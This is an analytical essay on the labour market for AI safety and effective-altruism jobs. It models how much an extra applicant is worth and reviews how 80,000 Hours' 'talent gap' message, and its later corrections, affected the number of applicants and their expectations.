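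The cost of each application depends mainly on how long people spend applying. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that applicants who got past the initial screening for its main hiring rounds spent another 1.9 hours each on average, with a range of 0.8 to 4.6. Only about half got that far, so the average over all applicants is roughly 0.9 hours, excluding the initial form. If the form takes an hour and applicants' time is worth $30 an hour, each application costs the applicant about $57. Half an hour of staff time at $100 an hour would bring the total to $107.

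On these figures the 101st applicant is worth having, since the $170 benefit is more than the $107 cost. Each further applicant adds less but costs the same, and the benefit falls below $107 at about 150 applicants. The employer pays only $50 of that cost, so it would want about 300. The prices are invented, but whenever applicants bear part of the cost, the employer will want more of them than is best overall.

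The value of another applicant depends more on the number of applicants per place than on the total number. A programme with ten places and 1,000 applicants gains about as much from one more applicant as an employer with one place and 100 applicants. A fellowship with thousands of applicants may therefore gain more from another applicant than one would expect from the total alone.

### When a few people are far better than the rest

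80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) used a simple spreadsheet model to explore why employers with many good applicants still hate to lose their first choice. If applicants' performance is normally distributed, employers shouldn't mind much, because the runner-up is nearly as good. But if it is log-normally distributed, most people achieve little and a few achieve a great deal, as with academic citations. A new applicant might then be almost as good as the current favourite, which makes the favourite easier to replace, or far better than everyone else, and so hard to replace. The second effect was stronger in the model, so the best candidate became harder to replace as more people applied.

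This happens only if ability is uneven enough. In a log-normal distribution, a number called sigma sets how uneven it is. 80,000 Hours found that the gap between the top two stayed constant at a sigma of 0.4. With a sigma of 1, the top 1% of people produce about 9% of the output. If a standard deviation is still worth $100,000, the top two of 101 applicants differ by about $213,000 on average at that sigma, and the 101st applicant is worth about $2,100, six times the figure for the normal distribution.

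Imperfect selection removes most of this advantage, because an employer gains from a star only if it can recognise one in advance. If its assessments correlate at 0.47 with the logarithm of performance, the natural scale for a log-normal distribution, the 101st applicant is worth about $370, roughly twice as much as when performance is normally distributed.

| | Normal | Log-normal, sigma of 1 |
|---|---|---|
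| Value of the 101st applicant, perfect selection | $360 | $2,100 |
| Value of the 101st applicant, realistic selection | $170 | $370 |
| Applicants at which one more stops being worth the total cost | About 150 | About 370 |
| Applicants at which one more stops being worth the employer's cost | About 300 | About 840 |

The last two rows assume realistic selection. A heavy tail can justify a much longer search, but the search still has a limit, and the employer still prefers a higher limit. 80,000 Hours wrote that in a job with high variance the 1,000th applicant could be almost as useful as the 100th. That would require the gap between the top two to be ten times as large among 1,000 people as among 100. With a sigma of 1 and perfect selection, the gap is only about 1.7 times as large, so the 1,000th applicant adds about a sixth as much as the 100th.

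80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) reported that the top 1% of workers in many regular jobs produce 3% to 4% of the output, whereas about 1% of the founders in a sample of start-ups held 80% of the equity. It is unclear which distribution fits AI safety jobs. Past results also exaggerate how much an employer could have known beforehand, because outcomes can be very unequal even when nobody could have predicted them, as in a lottery.

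*How much does performance differ between people?*, a fuller review by Daniel and Todd, found the clearest evidence of predictable stars in science, where early citations and International Mathematical Olympiad scores predict later success. The research left them slightly less confident that such distributions are widespread, but they still thought employers hiring experts should often act as if they are. A commenter objected that the kind of work matters. A publisher should want the best author it can find for an economics textbook, since hardly anybody buys the tenth-best one, but a landscaping company doesn't need the world's best landscaper.

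The case for attracting hundreds of extra applicants is much stronger for senior research posts than for operations jobs. Hiring a better researcher to choose a lab's next line of work probably makes more difference than hiring a better office manager, and operations jobs already have some of the largest applicant pools.

### Employers' estimates and applicants' hours

The 2024 survey of leaders offers a rough check on the invented prices. Rethink Priorities reported that leaders valued their first choice over their second by an average of $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. A participant in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'* gave the medians as $50,000 and $225,000. Dividing the medians by 101 makes one more applicant worth about $500 for a junior post and $2,200 for a senior one. Both are well above $107, and using the averages would roughly double them.

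But these estimates are shaky. The main survey had only 25 respondents. In the same discussion, Ball gave the estimates little weight because she thought they came from seven people, but that was the size of a companion survey. Rethink Priorities warned that some respondents may have misunderstood the questions, and their answers typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude.

Another commenter pointed out that the average gap is about a third of the total value of filling the post. Taken literally, this means an employer would be nearly indifferent between its first choice working two-thirds of the time and its second choice working full-time for the same salary. The commenter found this hard to believe for most jobs, especially junior ones.

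The commenter also doubted that hiring rounds are reliable enough to reveal such a gap. Even the SAT, an American university entrance test with many carefully designed questions, can't identify the single best student in a large group of good ones. Employers use fewer questions and mark them more subjectively. If running the same round five times would produce three or four different winners, the actual winner is probably not far ahead of the runner-up.

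Open Philanthropy's experience supports this. Muehlhauser wrote that his team usually didn't have a good idea of who would suit its research jobs until about two months into the trial, even though everyone in it had already done well on work tests.

The participant who supplied the medians replied that, with less testing, an employer might hire its tenth-best candidate instead of its second-best and lose much more than the survey suggests. That is a good argument for assessing existing applicants carefully, but not for attracting more.

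Even if the gap for a junior post is $50,000, another applicant is worth only about $40 once 1,200 people have applied, unless the gap grows with the number of applicants. Many of those applications may be worthless, but a serious newcomer still competes with the hundreds that aren't.

The cost estimate may also be too low. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism guessed the hours, and applicants often take much longer than employers expect. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* reports an average of about 15 hours per application, with a range from one hour to 50. At $30 an hour, 15 hours cost $450. If every applicant spent that long, an extra applicant in the normal case would stop being worth the total cost at about 40 applicants instead of 150. This applicant often reached late stages, so a typical one would spend less time. Still, the length of the process affects the answer at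 least as much as the distribution of talent does.

### The case for encouragement

80,000 Hours gave four reasons for applying even when the odds look poor. Being hired is usually worth many times the effort of applying, many people underestimate themselves, selection depends heavily on chance, and practice makes people better at applying. It also acknowledged that the standard rises quickly as more people apply. Someone two standard deviations above the average has an 81% chance of being the best of ten applicants but only a 10% chance of being the best of 100.

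A commenter in the 2025 discussion worked through the decision for one applicant. A 1% chance of an offer worth $20,000 is worth $200. If the person's time is worth $20 an hour, a one-hour first stage costs $20, while completing every stage might take 40 hours and cost $800 (the commenter put it at $400 by mistake). Applying therefore makes sense if most people are rejected after the first hour, but not if everyone has to do 40 hours of work before learning the result.

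Telling one suitable reader to apply may be good advice, but giving the same advice on a page that thousands of people read lowers each applicant's chance of being hired. The newcomers mostly reduce one another's chances.

Underconfidence is a stronger reason to encourage applications, because the people it deters may be better than those who apply. An 80,000 Hours staff member said in the 2025 discussion that women, people from ethnic minorities and people with certain personalities were more likely to rule themselves out. She was often most excited by candidates with good judgement and organisation, which are hard to describe in an advertisement. A warning to apply only if confident might put off some of these candidates. Ball, herself a woman from an ethnic minority, replied that people who think they are a poor fit may be right, and that a recruiter needn't question their judgement.

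The best evidence comes from Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round. Muehlhauser thought that 26% of the 58 people who did best on the work tests might not have applied without encouragement from the organisation. He thought the same of seven of the 17 people invited to a trial and three of the five hired. The people it encouraged evidently did well, but Muehlhauser counted anyone he thought had at least a 25% chance of not applying otherwise, so encouragement may have been decisive for only one of the three hires. The encouragement was also personal, and came from an employer with some reason to think each person might fit. A general appeal to apply reaches underconfident people, but also people who are already too optimistic about their chances.

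Some advisers also recommend applying as an easy way to find out what suits you. Open Philanthropy's *Our approach to recruiting a strong team* describes its work tests as useful to both sides, since a candidate who dislikes the tasks probably won't enjoy the job. That is true of realistic tests, but a candidate rejected without comment on the basis of a form learns almost nothing about their ability.

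### The case against a general appeal

In the 2026 discussion, the commenter who compared the movement to a restaurant short of tacos argued the opposite, that it should keep advertising jobs but say how many there are. The comparison is slightly unfair to employers, because a restaurant can serve any customer, while an employer may need the one person at the back of the queue. Employers therefore have a reason to want more applicants, but not to hide how many they have.

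*80,000 Hours says we need more people*, the post that started that discussion, argued that advisers should speak more plainly about the likely outcome for people outside the top few per cent. It said that a call for more people reads very differently from an admission that "a handful of elite roles exist and they are steadily growing". It argued that the second message would still interest an excellent candidate, while everyone else would know to make other plans.

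The critics are right about junior posts that already attract hundreds of serious applicants, where another general appeal would mostly add rejections. Senior posts that stay empty are different, because an extra applicant may fill a vacancy instead of displacing another suitable candidate. The leaders surveyed in 2024 valued filling a senior post at $1.45 million on average. Even if that is ten times too high, an application from someone with a 1% chance of being the only suitable candidate has an expected value of $1,450. Advisers should urge such people to apply, while making clear who the advice is for.

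### Changing how employers advertise and hire

Publishing the number of applicants is the easiest remedy. One participant in the 2025 discussion wanted every organisation to do this, and Ball said employers often didn't reply when she asked. The applicant who posted in 2019 would have chosen applications more carefully with such figures. An average can mislead, though, because it includes hopeless applications and doesn't measure the reader's own chance. Employers should also publish how many people passed the first stage, since a plausible candidate would learn much more from that.

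Ratios alone might deter underconfident people, so employers should also describe who they are looking for. Job seekers interviewed for *Thank You For Your Time* asked for advertisements that listed only what the work required, with a salary range and a closing date. Judgement and initiative are hard to list, but an employer could describe what recent finalists had done before they applied. This would give readers with similar experience a better reason to apply than general encouragement does.

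Another suggestion from those interviews was to close a round after 100 applications. In the normal case with realistic selection, the second hundred applicants add about $11,200 in total to the value of the hire and cost $10,700, so the cap would lose almost nothing. In the log-normal case they add about $26,000, so the cap would be a mistake. A cap would also favour automated applications over people with demanding jobs, because it rewards applying quickly. An employer could avoid that by accepting applications until a fixed date and drawing 100 at random.

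A short first stage saves more time than a cap, because most applicants leave the process before the long tasks. The Centre for Effective Altruism usually asks only two open questions on its form and estimates that a work trial takes 20 hours. The trial would take 54 people a total of 1,080 hours, compared with 40 hours for two people. But a quick screen will miss some good people, particularly those with unusual backgrounds.

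Paying applicants for tests deals most directly with the conflict of interest. If the employer in the example paid each applicant $57, it would bear the full cost of $107 and want about 150 applicants instead of 300. Paying everyone who submits a form would attract fake applications, but an employer can pay from the first substantial test onwards. Payment also helps candidates who couldn't otherwise afford to take part, though it doesn't give more free time to those who have little, such as a parent with a full-time job.

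Shared recruitment could help the runners-up. *Reforming talent acquisition processes within EA*, a forum post from February 2026, proposed that several organisations hold one competition, admit only as many people as they have vacancies, and assign each winner a job. It cited research by the recruiter Abraham Rowe, who found about 20 organisations willing to pool at least some of their hiring. He estimated that this would save them a total of 500 to 1,350 working hours a year, or only 25 to 68 hours per organisation. Applicants might save far more time, but nobody seems to have estimated how much.

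Coordination between employers has some theoretical support. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) modelled employers choosing whom to interview. In the model, the fewest applicants found jobs when employers simply pursued the highest scorers, more did when employers took their rivals' choices into account, and the most did when a central planner chose for everyone. Without coordination, several employers may compete for the same person and overlook another they would gladly have hired.

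A shared process may be difficult to run. According to the forum post, Coefficient Giving and two other organisations had discussed a common application and concluded that doing it well would be "extremely hard", because employers wanted such different things even from operations staff. The post's author disagreed and guessed, without data, that separate rounds improved the fit only from about 90% to 95%. Accepting one another's test results would be an easier first step, since each employer would still choose its own hires.

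Ball would go further and have employers approach people they already know or find in a talent directory before they advertise. She put the cost of a full round at about $20,000, while a recruiter warned that a bad hire could cost three to five times as much as a round. If both are right, skipping the round saves money unless it raises the chance of a bad hire by more than 20 to 33 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the value of finding somebody better through a round. A hiring manager in the discussion thought directories were a useful supplement but open rounds were fairer.

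UCLA Anderson Review described a model in which the employers that pay best and choose most skilfully hire the strongest candidates, and the people they reject apply elsewhere. Later employers then choose from a weaker pool, so another hundred applicants may add less than the calculations above suggest. But selection is unreliable enough that some rejected applicants will be excellent, and an employer can help others find them by passing on the names of its strongest runners-up. Open Philanthropy offered to do this for some of its best unsuccessful candidates in 2018.

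These reforms would increase the number of people hired only if they helped employers fill posts that would otherwise stay empty. Most applicants will still need a backup plan before they start applying. An unsuccessful applicant who spends 100 hours on applications while keeping a good job loses only those hours, but one who turns down other work or neglects marketable skills because they expect to be hired may lose years. Advice to apply is much safer when the adviser also helps the applicant choose an alternative they would be content with and agree on a date for turning to it.

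## What did the advisers admit and change, and did their message cause the surplus?

80,000 Hours corrected its message about talent gaps in November 2018, three years after Todd's original article and three months before "EA applicant" described 20 unsuccessful applications. *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* went through nine misconceptions and said the confusion was "partly our fault".

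### The nine misconceptions

Its main correction was that causes lack people with particular skills rather than talented people in general. For AI safety, it named machine learning researchers who understood the long-term risks, operations staff for small nonprofits or academic institutes, researchers for the disentanglement work Flynn had described, and policy experts for influential government posts. Its earlier articles had mentioned similar people, but it now drew a new inference from the shortage. Employers struggle most to fill jobs that need an unusual combination of skills, so a talent gap "may be evidence that most people can't easily contribute", which is the opposite of what many readers had inferred.

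80,000 Hours also warned that a shortage doesn't make a job easy to get. It put the acceptance rate of a typical application process at 1% to 10%, so even an employer three times as keen to hire as average would accept only 3% to 30%. This warning was useful but rather optimistic, because the few published rates for advertised jobs at EA organisations are around 2%, and tripling that gives only 6%. Keenness also can't raise the acceptance rate when an employer has only one vacancy to fill.

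It suggested that employers publish how many people applied for each job they filled. It told readers to keep a backup plan and added, "probably don't quit your job or bet the farm". It wasn't sure whether to encourage more applications or fewer, because it often saw people rule themselves out of jobs that would have suited them.

80,000 Hours sometimes defined an organisation as talent-constrained if suitable people would help it more by working there than by earning to give. In a footnote, it pointed out a flaw in this definition. Suppose one charity needs a chief operating officer and another needs a community organiser, and each hire would add the same value. The second charity looks more talent-constrained, but only because community organisers earn less elsewhere and so have less to donate.

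The ninth misconception was that shortages last. 80,000 Hours had recently seen some jobs attract so many good applicants that employers "couldn't differentiate between the top ones", although the same jobs would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier. Most of the other corrections concerned how readers had understood the claim of a shortage, but this one meant that the claim was no longer true for some jobs. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that this made careers hard to plan, because employers usually described what they would need over the next year or so, while people building skills needed to know what employers would want in five to 20 years.

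### What the annual reviews added

80,000 Hours prepared its annual review the following month but waited to hear from some of its largest donors before publishing it in May 2019. Staff had therefore written most of the review's admissions before the applicant's post appeared in February.

80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a page of admissions from successive reviews, lists the use of the term "talent gaps" among the "smaller mistakes" of 2018. The same list includes a data breach at a supplier and slow replies to people asking for advice. 80,000 Hours also wrote that it should have been more sceptical of its survey of leaders, especially the dollar values they put on recent hires, and that it had given too little thought to the senior staff time that new recruits take up. It decided to rely less on the figures but didn't think this changed its core advice.

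Another item on the list matters more for AI safety jobs because it concerns who could do the work. 80,000 Hours had kept changing its mind about how good a doctoral programme future technical researchers should be able to get into.

| Date | Suggested standard |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | A top-20 programme in computer science or mathematics |
| Early 2018, from people in the field | About a top-three programme in machine learning |
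| End of 2018 | A top-10 programme, with some doubt |
| 2026 | A top-10 programme in machine learning for future research leads; strong software engineers can apply for some jobs now |

If every programme admitted the same number of students, raising the standard from the top 20 programmes to the top 10 would rule out half of the people who had met it, and raising it to the top three would rule out 85%. Some people whom 80,000 Hours had advised in 2017 were still following the old recommendation, and it wasn't sure enough of the new one to tell them to switch. It thought they still had good alternatives in AI policy, machine learning engineering and earning to give. It admitted that it could have avoided the problem by finding out more about who was suited before giving the advice.

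In an appendix to the review, 80,000 Hours discussed whether it was demoralising some readers. Several people had told it that promoting extremely competitive careers might put off everyone else. It classed this as an "issue", reserving the word "mistake" for things it could reasonably have prevented. It found it hard to judge how serious the problem was, because respondents to its user survey overwhelmingly called its material motivating, even though it had also asked for negative feedback. But the survey probably missed many discouraged readers, since someone who stops reading a careers site after a year of rejections is unlikely to fill in its questionnaire.

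80,000 Hours wrote that it deeply regretted any negative impact on readers. It planned to make clearer who its advice was for and to consider being more open about the competition. But it decided to keep focusing on the fairly small group who could enter its priority paths, because it expected to do more good that way. It also thought that many people in the movement overestimated the competition in some of these paths. Some government jobs, for example, were within reach of a significant fraction of graduates.

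80,000 Hours came closest to answering rejected applicants' complaints in its review of 2019. It wrote that it had not made it clear enough that people could do a lot of good outside EA organisations. It said members had focused too much on jobs at those organisations, given how few there were, and that its own "miscommunications" may have been part of the reason. It had made the point in an earlier post, but complaints on the forum continued. It thought it should have written more short posts and raised the subject on its podcast.

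A year later, 80,000 Hours admitted that from about 2017 to 2019 it had given the impression that AI was the only long-term problem it cared about. In early 2020 one of its staff informally polled several committed members of the movement. They thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to its other long-term priorities, two to five times as highly as its staff really did. They also thought it wanted about twice as much of the movement's labour to go into AI as it actually did.

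80,000 Hours considered announcing that most members should not work on AI, but feared that readers would overreact. A similar earlier post about earning to give had "created a much stronger meme than we intended". 80,000 Hours instead broadened its lists of careers and problems. The caution was reasonable, since it still ranked AI safety as its top priority, but readers could more easily miss a gradual change of emphasis than an announcement.

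### What 80,000 Hours did not concede

In these admissions, the advisers never said that AI safety had enough people. In November 2018, 80,000 Hours still held that the field badly needed certain skills, because new funding had raised demand faster than supply. It said that people who could fill the gaps should usually make that their first priority, and that everyone else could build up their skills or earn to give.

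Its advice on how to prepare was less consistent. In the November article, it told readers to have a backup plan or to build widely useful "career capital" (skills, contacts and credentials that help later). In the review it drafted a month later, it favoured going straight for a job in a priority path over first spending a few years gaining general experience.

The two recommendations suit different people. Someone very likely to get an AI safety job may lose time by spending two years in consulting first, but consulting provides the general experience that someone who will probably be rejected needs. Since 80,000 Hours had just told readers that the most likely outcome was failure, the November advice was probably better for most of them.

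The way 80,000 Hours measured its own success may have made this harder to notice. It gave points for changes in people's career plans that it thought it had caused. Someone who moved into a promising job in a priority path, such as AI strategy research at FHI, typically counted for 100 points. Someone with a roughly 10% chance of getting such a job often counted for 10. Ten such people therefore counted for as much as one person who had got the job, although about nine of the ten would not get one.

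That is a sensible way to estimate the good done by the whole group, but it leaves out what the nine might lose. 80,000 Hours began recording negative changes in 2018, which could in principle have captured some of these losses. According to *80,000 Hours annual review released*, the number of 10-point changes grew from 19 in 2016 to 50 in 2017, and technical AI safety and other AI roles were among the main destinations.

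### What changed on the site

Most visibly, the term "skill bottlenecks" replaced "talent gaps". 80,000 Hours also recorded podcast episodes about work outside EA organisations and enlarged its job board, almost entirely with jobs at other employers. The board was gaining more than 50 vacancies a month at the end of 2018 and listing thousands a year by 2026. A larger board gives applicants more alternatives, but it can also send more applicants to every employer on it.

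Old articles were harder to deal with because the site had hundreds of pages and only the equivalent of two full-time staff working on its content, one of them mostly on the podcast. 80,000 Hours planned to automatically add a warning to old articles that they might no longer represent its views, unless someone confirmed they were still accurate. It also took down a career quiz from 2015 that often gave useless results.

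80,000 Hours found another problem with the forms it had used to invite readers to get in touch. Around 200 people had filled in a form for aspiring China specialists, which went to an outside contractor. At least one of them, and probably more, thought 80,000 Hours itself had turned them down for advice without replying. It redirected that form to its main advice application and removed several others that nobody was carefully monitoring.

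80,000 Hours last updated its mistakes page in early 2023 and now refers readers to its organisational reviews, so the lack of later entries about job-seekers doesn't mean it had nothing more to admit.

80,000 Hours' current career pages are much franker than those of 2017. As of August 2026, *AI safety technical research* lists the strong need for researchers and engineers as an advantage of the career. The drawbacks it lists include that jobs are difficult to get "due to a shortage of managers" and that the field can be very competitive to enter. Readers can see from the two lists how a field might need people and still turn them away.

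80,000 Hours also offers some concrete tests of ability. For example, Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Readers can use these tests to judge whether they are plausible candidates, but not to estimate how many others are. The list of drawbacks gives no acceptance rate, although 80,000 Hours had suggested eight years earlier that employers publish theirs.

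It reassures readers that people in the field have "lots of backup options". That was true of good software engineers for many years, but it may be less true for beginners now, since the employers Teichman interviewed expected to need fewer junior staff for routine technical work.

80,000 Hours follows its own advice to name a specific shortage in its 2026 career review, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*. It says that AI safety organisations struggle to find chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiting leads and programme managers. A top candidate might have led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of staff to 30, or from 30 to 100. 80,000 Hours warns that even people with impressive CVs will probably need to learn about AI safety first, and that employers often reject experienced applicants who don't show they understand the organisation's priorities.

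The review also tells such people that their expertise "will be in high demand" and that they should apply now and learn as they go. This encouragement has better support than the earlier articles had, because it is aimed at a much narrower group and nearly half of the vacancies counted in June 2026 had senior titles. An experienced manager could still be as disappointed by it as graduates were by those articles.

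80,000 Hours has also identified a newer shortage in fieldbuilding, which means recruiting, training and connecting people who work on AI safety. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that most people with the right skills prefer research or policy, which leaves serious gaps elsewhere. If readers respond as they did to its articles on operations, these gaps could also close before the slowest readers finish preparing.

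### Other advisers and employers

No other adviser or employer seems to have published a comparable list of mistakes, but several people have conceded parts of the critics' case. In the February 2026 discussion that Nick started, Barnes, of the 80,000 Hours job board, agreed that jobs at EA organisations were "indeed very competitive" and said the advisers' top career review now mostly highlighted other employers. Ula Zarosa doubted that anyone could describe the odds accurately without putting off some of the people charities needed. Zarosa also wanted the movement to bring back earning to give, because there weren't enough jobs for everyone.

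Hobbhahn, who has applied for AI safety jobs and hired for them, wrote in 2023 that most technology companies working on AI safety probably received more than 100 applications per position. Even someone among the top five candidates was more likely to be rejected than hired.

80,000 Hours advertised for operations staff in late 2019 and again in early 2020, but hired no one from either round. It later admitted that it had targeted the wrong people by looking for experience as an office manager or personal assistant, rather than for unusually capable people who shared its aims. After changing its approach, it hired someone in September 2020.

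This complicates the 2018 correction, in which 80,000 Hours told readers that employers lacked specific skills. In this case, 80,000 Hours had itself been too specific about what it was hiring for, and it needed something closer to general talent. Other employers could have left jobs empty for the same reason, but we can't tell from one case how many did.

Ngo warned in *The career and the community* that the new wording, "skills-constrained", could mislead people just as "talent-constrained" had. Readers might concentrate on skills and neglect credentials and contacts, which often matter as much. His example was a new policy centre in Washington, whose founders' networks and knowledge of American politics seemed to him as important as their skills.

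### Did the message create the false expectations?

The message could have made applicants expect to succeed, and it could also have increased the number of applicants. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger.

"EA applicant" and Melchin both said they had relied on the idea of a talent shortage and explained what they would have done otherwise. 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame for the confusion. Its readers are very unlikely to have learned the phrase "talent-constrained" from ordinary employers, who don't usually describe themselves that way.

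Ngo's case shows how indirect the influence could be. He had expected to get into AI safety easily but didn't remember reading any 80,000 Hours article that said it would be easy. He had picked up the impression mostly from other students. He thought the movement as a whole was responsible, since a committed member who had discussed careers for hundreds of hours wouldn't get a completely mistaken view from a few articles.

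That is a good reason not to blame 80,000 Hours alone, but it doesn't clear the organisation of responsibility. The slogan students repeated to one another may have come from 80,000 Hours, which was the movement's main source of career advice. Ngo also noted that advisers can cause harm while "saying only true things". When critics called its advice misleading, 80,000 Hours often replied that it had published the correct version all along. But most people hear career advice from friends, who pass on the headline and leave out the conditions.

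### Did it increase the number of applicants?

The timing is consistent with the message having contributed to the surplus. The calls for strategists and operations staff appeared in 2017 and 2018, and the best-known complaints about rejection followed within about two years. But Brundage had already called jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI "pretty competitive" in June 2017, before the appeals for operations staff. Open Philanthropy also opened a large public hiring round in early 2018, in which many applicants could be rejected at the same time.

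Evidence from the 2018 appendix suggests that 80,000 Hours changed what people applied for. After it promoted careers in operations, it noticed many more people talking about them. Several organisations told it that its job board had supplied a significant fraction of their applicants. When it raised the standard for recommending technical AI research, it recorded fewer career changes into that work.

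The third observation is the most interesting because the number changed in the expected direction when the advice changed. However, 80,000 Hours counted only people who said it had influenced them. If its advisers recommend research to fewer people, that count will fall even if the total number of applicants stays the same.

The job board's figures allow a rough estimate of how many applicants it supplied. At the end of 2018 the board listed about 100 jobs a month and sent more than 5,000 clicks a month to employers' sites, or about 50 per job. If one click in five led to an application, which is a guess, each job would have gained about ten applicants. That is about a fifth of the 54 or so that the Centre for Effective Altruism later received per round. These people also might have applied simply because they saw the vacancy, whatever they believed about talent gaps.

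80,000 Hours had overestimated how much it changed careers, which it called the most important mistake it found in 2019. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people behind its biggest successes in more detail what they would have done otherwise, and some gave 80,000 Hours much less credit than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that it had overstated its effect on the career changes it tracked by a factor of two. People already in the movement often had friends and other organisations pushing them in the same direction. If successful applicants overestimated the influence of 80,000 Hours, disappointed ones may have done so too.

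### Other causes of the surplus

The movement's growth is an obvious alternative explanation. By Todd's rough figures, membership about tripled between 2015 and 2020, so the number of applicants could have grown a lot even if nobody had mentioned a talent gap. But 80,000 Hours was responsible for part of that growth. In a survey of members that it quoted in the appendix, the share who had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours rose from 9% to 13% to 25% over successive years. By 2018 it was the largest source of new members. Some of them would have found the movement anyway, so its contribution was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

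Prestige can also produce a surplus of applicants, even if nobody claims that talent is scarce. Ngo argued that when many people apply for these jobs, others conclude that the jobs must be worth having, which makes employers more selective and the jobs more prestigious. People in these jobs also tend to be the most admired members of the movement, so students want to join them. Hobbhahn said that highly desirable jobs are hard to get in any field.

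Public interest in AI can't explain the rejections of 2018 and 2019, but it probably explains much of the later competition. In *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, 80,000 Hours says that interest in regulating AI grew after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Interest in the subject is not the same as job applications, but those have also risen in some places. MATS received about 50% more applications for summer 2026 than for the previous summer.

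*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes how Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, took the newer route. In late 2025 she was worried about what AI was doing to her trade when a website recommended a video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The video gripped her, and she decided to move into AI safety. Talk of talent gaps played no part at this stage, but the video came from AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, so the advisers still helped to create an applicant.

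A weak graduate job market is a poor explanation for the first wave. Unemployment in the United States was around 4% or lower in 2018 and 2019, and several of the disappointed applicants had good alternatives, which was partly why they felt misled. A weak job market could matter more now, especially if AI is reducing junior hiring elsewhere, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on applications to AI safety jobs. Automation also makes applying easier. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* said employers had to sort through growing numbers of applications, including some prepared with AI.

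The evidence can rule out some causes for particular years, but it can't show how much the message, the movement's growth and the employers' prestige each increased the number of applicants in 2018. 80,000 Hours contributed to all three. Public interest in AI and the expansion of fellowships seem to be more important causes of the 2026 surplus than a phrase the advisers abandoned eight years earlier.

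The message could have been a major cause of the competition without being the reason most applicants were rejected, so the exact share of applicants it brought in may not matter much. If 100 equally good people apply for one job, and 40 of them would not have applied without the message, then without those 40 each remaining applicant's chance would rise from 1% to about 1.7%. The employer would still reject 59 of the 60.

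### Did the corrections reduce the crowding?

There is little sign that they did. By 2025, 80,000 Hours was receiving around 100 applications or more in its own hiring rounds, and some fellowships were rejecting more than 95% of applicants. *Rejected from all the "EA" Jobs you applied for?*, from September 2025, opens by asking readers whether they have been turned down for every EA job 80,000 Hours lists, and welcomes them to the club. In the 2026 discussion, a participant complained that people were still "constantly being pushed to apply" for jobs and fellowships that organisations knew had too many applicants.

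The competition might have been even worse without the corrections, and nobody has comparable figures from before and after November 2018. But the corrections probably had only a small effect, because they were much less memorable than the original claim and reached some readers only as a passing mention. The December EA Newsletter (2018) took half a sentence to note that 80,000 Hours had released an article on misconceptions about talent gaps. The applicant whose post appeared two months later had read most of the organisation's advice and still described the old message.

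Most of the corrections also left people with the same reason to apply. A graduate who learns that AI safety lacks specific skills may decide to acquire them, and then compete with everyone else who made the same decision. Advice about who should not apply, or about how many people had already applied, would have been more likely to reduce the number of applicants. 80,000 Hours came closest to giving such advice when it raised its standard for technical research.
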